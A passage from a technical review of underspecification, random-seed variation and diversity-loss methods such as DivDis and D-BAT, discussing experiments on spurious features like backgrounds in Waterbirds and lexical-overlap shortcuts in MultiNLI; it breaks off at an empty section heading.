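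Jordan doesn't know why variation appears with unfamiliar data, but the results fit a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for logistic regression. If a feature never occurs in the training data, training never adjusts its weight. The weight keeps its random starting value, which affects the output only when the feature appears in new data.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what seed variation means for claims that one medical imaging model is better than another. They add the variance between seeds to the usual sampling variance of the difference in scores:

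SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²

A larger test set shrinks SE but not the δ terms. With δ at one percentage point for both models, an observed lead of one point has about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction, even with unlimited test data. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, a lead had to exceed three points before it was convincing. But they took δ from studies with test sets of only 16 to 188 cases. On such small sets, Jordan's coin flips probably cause a good part of the variation between seeds, and SE already includes some of that variation. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets.

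### The newest replications

A clear recent example comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, with different random seeds. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the data. The share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

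The seed also affected fairness between groups of speakers. Error rates for Black speakers, for whom the models performed worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide, so a published fairness table with such intervals would understate the uncertainty. Most of the variation remained when dropout was switched off. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced it on most measures, but training for three passes through the 460 hours instead of one slightly increased it. Six runs are too few for precise estimates, though a ratio of over 200 between the two spreads is hard to attribute to chance. A model four times as large showed a similar pattern over three runs, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

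Larger language models may depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models became alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. These results are averages over text, so two models could match closely on them and still differ on the unusual inputs used in a stress test.

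Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found differences between models that appeared only after further training. They pretrained 278 small language models, varying only the seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the models any coordinates. The final losses fell within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

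On new examples of the same sort, the median model got 89% right. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing a model by its pretraining loss would hardly have helped, because only two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss.

Yang and Park traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. When they trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal activations, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy its outputs, which were already similar to theirs, left accuracy at about 7%. The setup is synthetic, but copying activations also helped in two small Pythia models trained on real text. A diversity loss that compares only predictions could miss such a difference.

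### DivDis groups functions by their predictions

Since labelled data can't distinguish between the members of the ε-optimal set, Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should cover the set as fully as possible. They appeal to the maximum entropy principle, which recommends spreading belief over all the possibilities that fit what is known. Covering the set adds other hypotheses without excluding the simple one. This matters because the learner's inductive bias may often be a good reason for a preference, as it is whenever the simple feature is the intended one.

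The ε-optimal set is far too large to cover function by function. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two functions f and g as equivalent if they give the same answer for every input in the unlabelled target data 𝒟:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for all x in 𝒟

They call the resulting collection of groups the 𝒟ε-optimal set. Suppose 𝒟 consists of one cow on sand and one camel on grass. Every accurate classifier belongs to one of at most four groups, because there are four ways to label two pictures. Two networks that differ only in the numbering of their hidden units fall into the same group, as they should. With n pictures and two classes, there are at most 2ⁿ groups, which is finite but still huge for a real data set. The choice of pictures determines which differences between classifiers put them in different groups.

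### The loss

DivDis trains one network whose final layer has several copies, called heads. Each head fᵢ produces its own prediction from features that all the heads share. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the labelled data, which is small when a head gives high probability to the correct labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms, which use only the unlabelled data.

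MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. If p(a, b) is the share of pictures for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, then

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The table shows this calculation for two heads that each label half the unlabelled pictures "cow". The values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

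| Predictions of the two heads | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | "Cow", "camel" | "Camel", "cow" | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Exactly opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Same for three quarters of pictures | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

For identical heads, the sum has two nonzero terms, each 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25), which add up to log 2 ≈ 0.69. Opposite heads give the same total, because one head's answer still determines the other's. Independent heads score zero, because p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) in every cell and log 1 = 0.

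A head could also reach zero by labelling every unlabelled picture "cow", since a constant answer carries no information. The last term of the loss prevents this. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a head's overall proportions of labels, p(ŷᵢ), are from proportions p(y) that the developer chooses in advance, such as those in the training set. If p(y) is half cows and half camels, a head that always predicts "cow" incurs a penalty of 0.69. A head that gave both classes a probability of 50% for every unlabelled picture would incur neither penalty, so the loss doesn't strictly force a head to make confident predictions.

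### Independence, not opposition

D-BAT rewards its second model for disagreeing with the first. Lee and colleagues object that two functions can disagree on every input and still rely on the same feature. Suppose one head labels unlabelled pictures with grass "cow" and those with sand "camel". A head that does the reverse disagrees every time but also uses only the background. To fit the training labels, this second head would have to treat the unlabelled pictures differently from the training pictures, which a network might learn to do if the two sets look different.

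Independence is also closer to how the intended pair behaves. If the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, the animal classifier and the background classifier agree on exactly half of them and have zero mutual information. A loss that rewards opposition would push them to disagree more often, even though that means mislabelling cows on grass. But the argument depends on the mixture. If three quarters of the unlabelled pictures showed the usual combinations, the intended pair would incur the penalty of 0.13 in the table.

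Independence also avoids D-BAT's difficulty with a third model in two-class tasks, because any number of heads can be independent if there are enough features. Lee and colleagues tested this on Teney and colleagues' four-picture collages. With two heads, the best head for house numbers scored 66.5% and the best for vehicles 51.5%. With four, these scores rose to 75.1% and 53.4%. Four heads did about as well as 16 separate models with the gradient penalty, except on vehicles, where the four heads were hardly better than chance. The 96 penalised models were still better on average.

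Lee and colleagues also doubled the width and height of the collages. On these larger images, their own implementation of the gradient penalty found only the MNIST digit, whereas DivDis still found house numbers and garments. They suggest that a penalty on input gradients, unlike a penalty on predictions, becomes less effective as the number of pixels grows.

### Choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a head once training has finished.

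In active querying, the developer ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree (Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads). The developer then labels the few inputs with the most disagreement and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each of these inputs. On the digit-and-photograph images, one label was enough to choose between the heads.

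With random querying, the developer labels a random sample instead. This can happen before training, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the heads, but some labels go to inputs on which the heads agree. The same task needed about 32 labels. Lee and colleagues prove that, to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the gap in error between the best head and the second best. For two heads and 95% certainty, the formula gives 36 labels if the gap is 50 points and 877 if it is 10. Going from two heads to 64 with a gap of 10 points less than doubles the number, to 1,570. The gap thus matters much more than the number of heads, although a small gap also means that choosing the second-best head does little harm.

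Heat maps can show a person that two heads label the same training picture correctly for different reasons, one because of the digit and the other because of the car. This needs no labels from the new setting, but the person has to know which region should matter and be able to see it. Existing outlines of the objects could replace the person.

### Birds on the wrong background

The most direct test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Lee and colleagues removed the 240 training pictures (of 4,795) in which bird and background didn't match, so the two were perfectly correlated. The unlabelled pictures came from the original validation set, which includes mismatched ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. Every method used an ensemble with two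 members.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8 |
| Plain ensemble, then choosing the better member | 36.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 33.4 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Choosing a member of the plain ensemble gained only 1.2 points, so DivDis's advantage comes from its different hypotheses, not from the extra labels. The DivDis paper reports a similar result on a toy task with three features, where separately trained models all used roughly the same mix of features. Removing the last term of the loss lowered accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.5%.

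The comparison with the gradient penalty is less informative because it used two models, far fewer than the penalty's designers recommend. In a fairer test, other methods received labelled pictures from the target data. DivDis did better with four labels than either retraining on the enlarged data or refitting a network's last layer did with 128.

In a separate comparison on the same data, a single ordinary model had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0 ± 1.5%. This is so far below the plain ensemble's 34.8% that the two experiments must differ in their training details. Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary models had all learned the background. Because their scores varied so little, D'Amour and colleagues' test, which retrains a model with new seeds, would hardly have revealed that these data are underspecified in Lee and colleagues' sense.

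DivDis did well in most of the other tasks with a complete correlation. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another and words such as "never" are the spurious feature, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 71.5%. It beat the other methods on three of four tasks built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The exception was recognising wavy hair when high cheekbones predicted every label, where DivDis reached 67.1% and an ordinary model 71.9%. The ordinary model seems to have relied mostly on the hair, which left little for a second hypothesis to improve. DivDis's lead also depends on how strict the correlation is. It disappeared on the digit-and-photograph images once the training set contained enough mismatched pairs.

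### Hospitals and hair colour

On the tumour images of Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% at a hospital outside the training data. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images scored 86.7%, and the rest scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis uses target labels to choose between its hypotheses and the other methods don't, so part of its lead may come from the labels. Nobody has identified the features that the successful model used, either here or for D-BAT's 93.1%.

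The chest X-rays are a better test of the premise because their spurious feature is natural and known. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models separated healthy patients from patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. The AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, and fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with a drain. The chosen head apparently relied a little more on the lung, but the improvement is much smaller than the one on Waterbirds. It also required balancing the unlabelled X-rays between patients with and without drains, which requires knowing who has one.

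DivDis's weakest result came on the ordinary CelebA benchmark, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. The correlation in this benchmark is incomplete, so the training set contains counterexamples that Just Train Twice can emphasise. But reaching 81.1% requires tuning on validation data that record each person's gender. When the researchers tuned on average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

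## Do separately trained models already differ enough?

A plain ensemble needs no diversity loss, no unlabelled data and no extra weight to tune. If changing the seed a few times produced an animal classifier, a developer would have no reason to use anything more complicated. The models that D'Amour and colleagues retrained differed enough to make this seem possible, but in the simplicity bias experiments every run relied on the same feature.

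### Plain ensembles on slab data

Shah and colleagues tested plain ensembles on two of their synthetic data sets and got opposite results. In one data set, every coordinate had five slabs, so all the features were equally simple, and each predicted every label. The researchers kept the training set small, so that single networks overfitted and got only about 75% of new examples right. Networks with different starting weights relied on different coordinates, and ensembles of five and ten networks scored about 15 and 20 percentage points higher than single ones. If networks that are each right 75% of the time made errors independently, a majority vote of five would be right about 90% of the time and a vote of ten about 95%, which matches these gains.

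The other data set had the same noisy linear coordinate, but half of the examples were in the overlapping band instead of 10%. A network using only that coordinate could reach at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on that coordinate, and ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. The networks misclassified the same examples, so combining their votes did not correct any errors.

Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape, but they didn't test this on photographs. Their experiments on two data sets show that training with a new seed can lead a model to learn different features only when no feature is easier to learn than the rest.

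### A hundred copies of BERT

Language models provide a test on natural data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the sentence task from the DivDis experiments. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on held-out data was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run.

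The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so it wrongly predicts that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model using the subsequence shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words in it, and one using the constituent shortcut predicts that a sentence implies any complete phrase in it. The table gives accuracy in percent over the 100 runs.

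| Shortcut | Range where it gives the right answer | Range where it gives the wrong answer | Mean where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98 | 5–55 | 28 |
| Subsequence | 98–100 | 1–14 | 5 |
| Constituent | 96–100 | 3–24 | 13 |

A model that always followed a shortcut would score 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

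Jordan found that luck with particular test examples affects a language model's accuracy, as it does in image networks. Across 1,000 runs in which the smaller version of BERT learned to recognise paraphrases, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but real differences between the models had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. Luck can't explain the 12-point standard deviation in the results for lexical overlap, because under Jordan's coin-flip model, chance would produce at most 5 points even if the test had only 100 sentence pairs.

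These results suggest how to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. The seed changed how strongly a model relied on lexical overlap, and so changed its behaviour a great deal, but every model still relied on the shortcut. Even the best run was only slightly better than chance on examples where the shortcut fails. Similarly, ten cow classifiers might give the background from 60% to 95% of the weight and still all mislabel most cows on sand.

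How much an ensemble would help depends on the type of sentence. When two nouns swapped places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so a developer with a few labelled examples could pick a run far better than the average. With passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers" followed by "the senators helped the managers", the best of the 100 runs scored only 4%, so choosing the best run would not help. Voting would not help either, because the mean was 1%, which means a majority of the runs could be right on at most 2% of the pairs.

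### More than a change of weight

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same MultiNLI models and found something that a simple change of weight doesn't explain. They blended the parameters of two models in varying proportions:

θ = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

If the held-out loss stays low for every α between 0 and 1, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good parameter settings. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them.

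The models fell into two basins. Those in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one took sentence structure into account but tended to use the constituent shortcut. Models that detect duplicate questions also fell into two basins. Those near the middle of a basin settled more firmly into it as training continued, so longer training wouldn't have made them all alike.

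Different seeds can therefore lead to different strategies, but the division isn't sharp, because models near the edge of one basin behaved a little like those in the other. Both strategies are shortcuts, and no run got more than 24% right where the constituent shortcut fails. An ensemble with models from both basins would be more varied than one from a single basin, but it still wouldn't contain a model that reliably gets those cases right.

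### Disagreement without different features

Research on deep ensembles, which are plain ensembles of neural networks, seems to give a more encouraging answer. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starting weights with snapshots of one network during training. The snapshots made similar predictions, while the separately started networks disagreed much more, even when they were equally accurate.

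The difference was also large on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested networks trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles on images of house numbers, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart their predicted probabilities were. The divergence was 0.384 for separately started networks and 0.153 for snapshots of one network. Other ways of producing variants of a single trained network gave values between 0.034 and 0.155.

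These figures show why ensembles are useful for averaging and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that the networks use different features. Two networks that both rely on a handwritten digit can still disagree when the digit is smudged. Fort and colleagues even found that runs on graphics processors gave slightly different predictions when they had the same starting weights and the same batches of data. To find out whether one network uses the background and another the animal, we need test images in which the background and the animal suggest different labels.

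### When all runs make the same choice

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used test images of this kind. They trained networks on images in which several features each predicted every label, then tested them on images where the features conflicted. They used two collections of images, one of simple drawings that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, and one of photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained three very different types of network ten times each, with new starting weights each time.

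On the drawings, all three types of network relied mainly on colour. Two of them scored close to 100% when colour determined the correct answer and about 33% (chance with three classes) when another feature did. The preference was weaker on the faces, where the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order held across runs. When the researchers left out the preferred feature, the networks mostly used size for the drawings and gender for the faces.

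The faces are natural photographs, so shared preferences aren't limited to digits and slabs. However, the researchers selected the photographs to make the features perfectly correlated. The three labelled features also didn't fully account for the networks' predictions, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled feature.

Training data can determine whether runs agree. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, but a model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the inserted clause. The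 training questions included only cases where the rules agree.

The models also had to copy other statements word for word, and the researchers varied these statements across versions of the data. They trained 50 models on each version, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions.

- When none of the copied statements had a clause between subject and verb, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule.
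- When all of the copied statements had such a clause, the runs strongly favoured the correct rule.
- Mixtures of the two types divided the runs. With 10% of the simpler statements, for example, the runs that settled on a rule scored close to either 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar questions. Others kept switching between the rules during training.

The questions were equally ambiguous each time. A plain ensemble would have contained both rules if trained on the mixed data, but probably only one if trained on the other data.

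The design of the network matters too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal counts but isn't properly nested.

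The models varied in depth, number of attention heads and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with 15 random variations of each of the 18 designs. Models with two or three layers learned one rule or the other, depending on these settings and on the seed. One-layer models never learned nesting, so an ensemble of them would contain no nesting classifier, however many seeds a developer tried. A diversity loss could help only if a one-layer network can represent the nesting rule.

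Weight decay made two-layer models favour the nesting rule but one-layer and three-layer models favour the counting rule. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on the training settings. Developers therefore can't reliably predict what an ensemble's models will share by judging which feature looks simpler to them.

### A shared preference for a mixture

In a toy task from Lee and colleagues, networks don't settle on one feature. Each input is a point (x, y), and its two coordinates are the features. Training points in one class have negative x and positive y, and those in the other have positive x and negative y, so either coordinate is enough to classify them. The target data cover all four quadrants, and only x determines the correct label there.

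An ordinary classifier can also separate the training classes with a diagonal line that uses both coordinates equally, predicting the first class whenever y > x. If the target points are spread evenly, it gets 75% of them right, compared with 100% for a classifier that uses only x and 50% for one that uses only y. DivDis with two heads found one classifier based mainly on x and another based mainly on y.

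In a three-feature version, Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature and each model's output. They scaled the three correlations to add up to one and plotted every model as a point in a triangle. A model that uses only one feature lies at a corner, and a model that uses all three equally lies at the centre. Separately trained models clustered near the centre, while the DivDis heads lay much closer to the corners.

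Counting linear pieces can't explain this result. The diagonal line has one piece, but so does a line that uses only x or only y. Equal simplicity doesn't explain it either, because Shah and colleagues' networks relied on different coordinates when every coordinate had five slabs. The difference probably comes from how the features are learned. Every training example pushes linear features consistently, so the weights of all three grow together. Slabs get no such push, so small random differences can determine which coordinate a network learns first.

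A plain ensemble can therefore fail whenever its members share a preference, whatever that preference is for. They may all prefer the simplest feature, as with the linear coordinate, or a mixture. In the grammar experiment, they could even all prefer the rule that looks more complex. If a developer had wanted the rule that moves the first auxiliary, training with new seeds on the data that favoured the main-clause rule would probably not have produced it.

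All of these could be preferences for simplicity, properly defined. Lee and colleagues call the diagonal boundary the simplest function, and Qin and colleagues argue that tree-like rules are more efficient for sentences with inserted clauses. Simplicity may well explain why runs agree, but a diversity loss pushes models away from one another, so it can help with any shared preference, whatever its cause.

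### Where a diversity loss helps

The usefulness of a diversity loss depends on whether the intended hypothesis scores clearly better than the alternatives on held-out examples, and whether independent runs tend to learn the same hypothesis.

| | Runs share a preference | Runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **The data settle the answer** | Shah and colleagues' noisy linear coordinate. A diversity loss could help find the better feature, and held-out accuracy would then identify it. | Jordan's runs of the larger BERT. Held-out accuracy can identify the better runs, so a diversity loss adds little. |
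| **The data leave it open** | Lee and colleagues' three-feature task. A diversity loss finds hypotheses that retraining misses, and choosing between them takes extra information. | Qin and colleagues' mixed grammar data. Retraining finds both rules, so a diversity loss could at most reduce the number of runs. Choosing still takes extra information. |

The left-hand column shows that simplicity bias and underspecification can occur separately. The noisy linear coordinate is a case of simplicity bias without underspecification. In the three-feature task, the data are ambiguous, but the networks don't favour one simplest feature. As on Waterbirds, the separately trained models are so alike that comparing them would probably not reveal the ambiguity.

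The developer is best off when the intended feature fits the training data better than the spurious one, because choosing a model then takes no labels from the new setting. But the spurious feature can also fit better, as it did when Lee and colleagues added noise to the intended coordinate of their two-feature task. DivDis still found a classifier for each coordinate, but choosing between them by held-out accuracy would have selected the wrong one.

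Noise in an easy feature can weaken the models' shared preference for it. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes a network that preferred a low-level visual cue to more abstract symbols when both predicted the label. When the experimenters put false patterns into the low-level cue, the network began to use the symbols as well. Shah and colleagues' networks still did not use the slabs in a similar situation, so the effect of noise depends on details that neither experiment isolates.

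Jordan's 1,000 runs of the larger BERT produced models that clearly differed in quality. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the real differences between them had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points. They are still an imperfect example of runs that differ, because nobody measured whether the models used different features.

Most natural tasks probably lie between the two columns. The 100 MultiNLI models differed widely on sentences with swapped nouns but were almost uniformly wrong on passive ones. A developer might therefore need a diversity loss for one feature of a task and not for another.

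### How many seeds are enough

The distinction between shared and varied preferences also depends on how many models someone trains. If a share p of all runs learns the intended feature, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of success if p is 20%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. A diversity loss that reliably finds the feature with two models would take much less compute than 299 ordinary runs, even though the ordinary runs would probably succeed too.

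*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models trained to add numbers and tested on longer sums than those in training. Over many seeds, the runs formed two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed. A study with only one or a few seeds is likely to report something close to the most common result and miss the rarer group.

By the same formula, if ten runs all give the same outcome, up to 26% of all runs could still behave differently, at 95% confidence. The limit is 9% for Teney and colleagues' 32 ordinary collage networks, which all used the MNIST digit, and 6% for 50 runs that agree. These experiments are good evidence of a strong shared bias toward one feature, but they can't show that retraining would never find another.

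### An experiment that would settle the matter

No experiment described so far measures feature use over many seeds on natural data while varying how simple the spurious feature is. Scimeca and colleagues came closest, using photographs of faces, but they trained only ten networks of each type and removed the preferred feature instead of making it gradually harder to learn. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models on natural text but used a single training set, so the difficulty of the shortcut never changed.

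A better experiment could use animal photographs with several versions of the background, from a plain colour to detailed scenery that is hard to classify. The researchers would first measure how many examples a network needs to learn each background when nothing else predicts the label. They would then train at least 100 networks on each version, with animal and background perfectly correlated. Finally, they would test the networks on images where the two conflict, to measure how much each network relies on either feature.

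If simplicity causes the shared preference, nearly all the networks should classify by the background when it is easy to learn, and they should begin to differ as it becomes about as hard to learn as the animal. If they still agree when the two are equally hard, as in the three-feature task, something other than a difference in simplicity must be causing the agreement. The experiment should also compare a diversity loss with plain retraining, using the same total compute for each. If 100 ordinary networks usually included an animal classifier, a developer could get one by retraining and use the new labels only to pick it out.

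## Is it enough that many accurate models exist?

A diversity loss pushes a network away from the hypothesis it would otherwise learn, so there has to be another accurate hypothesis for it to learn instead. Large Rashomon sets seem to provide one. Experiments on DivDis suggest that the methods need such alternatives. But alternatives alone are not enough, because most hypotheses that fit the training data are useless on new inputs.

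### When the data rule out the alternatives

Lee and colleagues varied how ambiguous the training set was, using the digit-and-photograph images with the vehicle as the intended feature. Their "mix ratio" is 0 when digit and vehicle are completely correlated, and 1 when the training images follow the target distribution, which combines digits and vehicles at random. If a fifth of the training images came from the target distribution, half of that fifth would be mismatched, and a digit classifier would get 10% of the training labels wrong.

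The researchers compared DivDis with ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst-performing subgroup instead of the average error. At a ratio of 0, DivDis scored over 75% on the target images, while the other three methods did no better than chance. The gap closed as the ratio rose, because with more mismatched pairs the digit classifier no longer fits the training data well, and ordinary training can learn the vehicles from those pairs.

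Group DRO fails under complete correlation because the subgroups that matter, such as cows on sand, contain no training examples. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports the same failure on a completely correlated version of Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 38.9% with Group DRO and 43.2% with ordinary training. The paper's method identifies concepts that are spuriously linked to a class and discourages the model from using them, which raised worst-group accuracy to 57.9%. Discouraging unrelated concepts gave only 46.6%. The gain was similar on a collection of online comments (18.6% to 31.3%) but tiny on CelebA (9.6% to 10.4%). These results suggest that a developer can reach a second hypothesis without training several models, if something other than the labels indicates what to avoid.

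The alternative doesn't have to fit the training data exactly as well as the default. When D-BAT's first model gives a class a probability of 90%, the second model can lower its agreement penalty by 1.51 by giving that class 10% instead of 90%. The penalty is multiplied by α, so this change lowers the total loss if it adds less than 1.51α to the training loss. The weight α therefore works much like the margin of a Rashomon set. The second model can fit much worse than the first when α = 1, but it has to fit almost as well when α = 0.0001, the value Pagliardini and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

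Lee and colleagues concede that the heads can't diverge if only one function achieves a low training loss. That case is rare for a large network, because a network that can fit any set of labels can fit every training picture and still give a cow in the desert either label.

### A thousand ways to label ten pictures

Benoit and colleagues consider how this flexibility affects the search. If a model class can represent every possible labelling, the training data determine only the answers on the training pictures. With q classes and n new pictures, there are qⁿ possible labellings, all compatible with perfect training accuracy. Two classes and ten new pictures give 1,024 labellings, only one of which is entirely correct.

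Trying labellings at random would almost never find an accurate one. Of all the ways to label 100 pictures with two classes, only about one in 1.8 billion gets at least 80 right.

The search is much easier in a small model class. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on their toy task with two coordinates, and together the heads covered the range of lines that fit the training data. If we consider only lines through the centre, a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees describes each one. Twenty evenly spaced lines would include one that is within 2.5 degrees of the correct boundary and misclassifies only about 1% of the target points. Such coverage is impossible for networks that can label each picture independently.

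### Seven different hypotheses, all useless

Benoit and colleagues prove that a diversity loss can fail to avoid this problem even when it spreads the hypotheses out. Their Proposition 2 states that, for n new inputs with two classes, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none gets more than half the inputs right.

With four inputs, the proposition promises seven such hypotheses. Suppose the correct labels are 1111. The seven can be:

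0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110

The first model gets every input wrong, and the other six each get two right. Any two of the seven agree on either two inputs or none. The collection is as diverse as the methods require, but its best models get only half the inputs right, no better than a coin toss.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2n binary strings of length n in which any two strings differ in at least half their positions. We can turn any one of these strings into the correct labelling by flipping the positions where the two differ. If we flip the same positions in all the other strings, the number of positions in which any two strings differ stays the same. The other 2n − 1 strings therefore differ from the correct labelling, and from each other, in at least half their positions.

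The proposition is stated for any number of inputs, but Hadamard codes exist only for certain lengths, such as four but not ten. For ten inputs, the largest collection of this kind has 11 hypotheses instead of 19. This hardly affects the argument, since DivDis and D-BAT usually train only two hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for q classes, where q is prime and the number of inputs is a power of q. No hypothesis in that collection gets more than 1/q of the inputs right.

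The result applies to the actual diversity losses too. Suppose the four inputs are pictures of two cows and two camels, with correct labels 1100. Two DivDis heads that output 1010 and 1001 are independent and predict each class half the time, so their diversity penalty is zero. Two D-BAT models could output 1010 and 0101, which disagree on every picture. Each of these heads and models labels exactly two pictures correctly.

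The proposition describes a worst case, and training may never return such a collection. On several data sets, the methods clearly find good hypotheses. But the proposition implies that fitting the training data and disagreeing elsewhere can't explain this success, so something else must guide the search towards useful hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues conclude that it is the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

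### Hypotheses that networks learn reliably

Benoit and colleagues use an agreement score to check whether diverse hypotheses still follow this bias. They label a set of images with the hypothesis being tested, then train two new networks on those labels from different starting weights. The score is the share of images outside that set on which the two networks agree. Both networks should extend the labels in the same way if the labels follow a pattern that networks readily learn, whereas arbitrary labels give them no common pattern to extend.

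One experiment divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and used group membership as the correct label. The spurious feature was a different labelling that networks were known to learn reliably, and the training set included only images on which the two labellings agreed. A second experiment used Waterbirds. The networks in the table had no pretraining.

| Hypothesis | Agreement score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Agreement score, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds (%) |
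|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100 | 0.84 | 100 |
| Random labels on new images | 0.63 | 50 | 0.55 | 50 |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1 | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| Found by DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3 | 0.91 | 28.9 |

The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis score about as high as the correct labels and far higher than random labels. The diversity loss therefore didn't lead the networks to arbitrary labellings. Two other architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with scores between 0.85 and 0.90.

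Random labels are a weak baseline, though, because a network is bound to learn labels produced by a similar network more easily than random ones. The score also depends on everything that influences training, so a high value doesn't show that the hypothesis is simple.

The accuracy columns show that only the right kind of bias helps. On CIFAR-10, networks could reliably learn the hypotheses, but these were only 7 to 10 points more accurate than chance. Starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. The agreement scores hardly changed (0.86 for both methods), so pretraining changed which learnable hypotheses the methods found.

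### The choice of network

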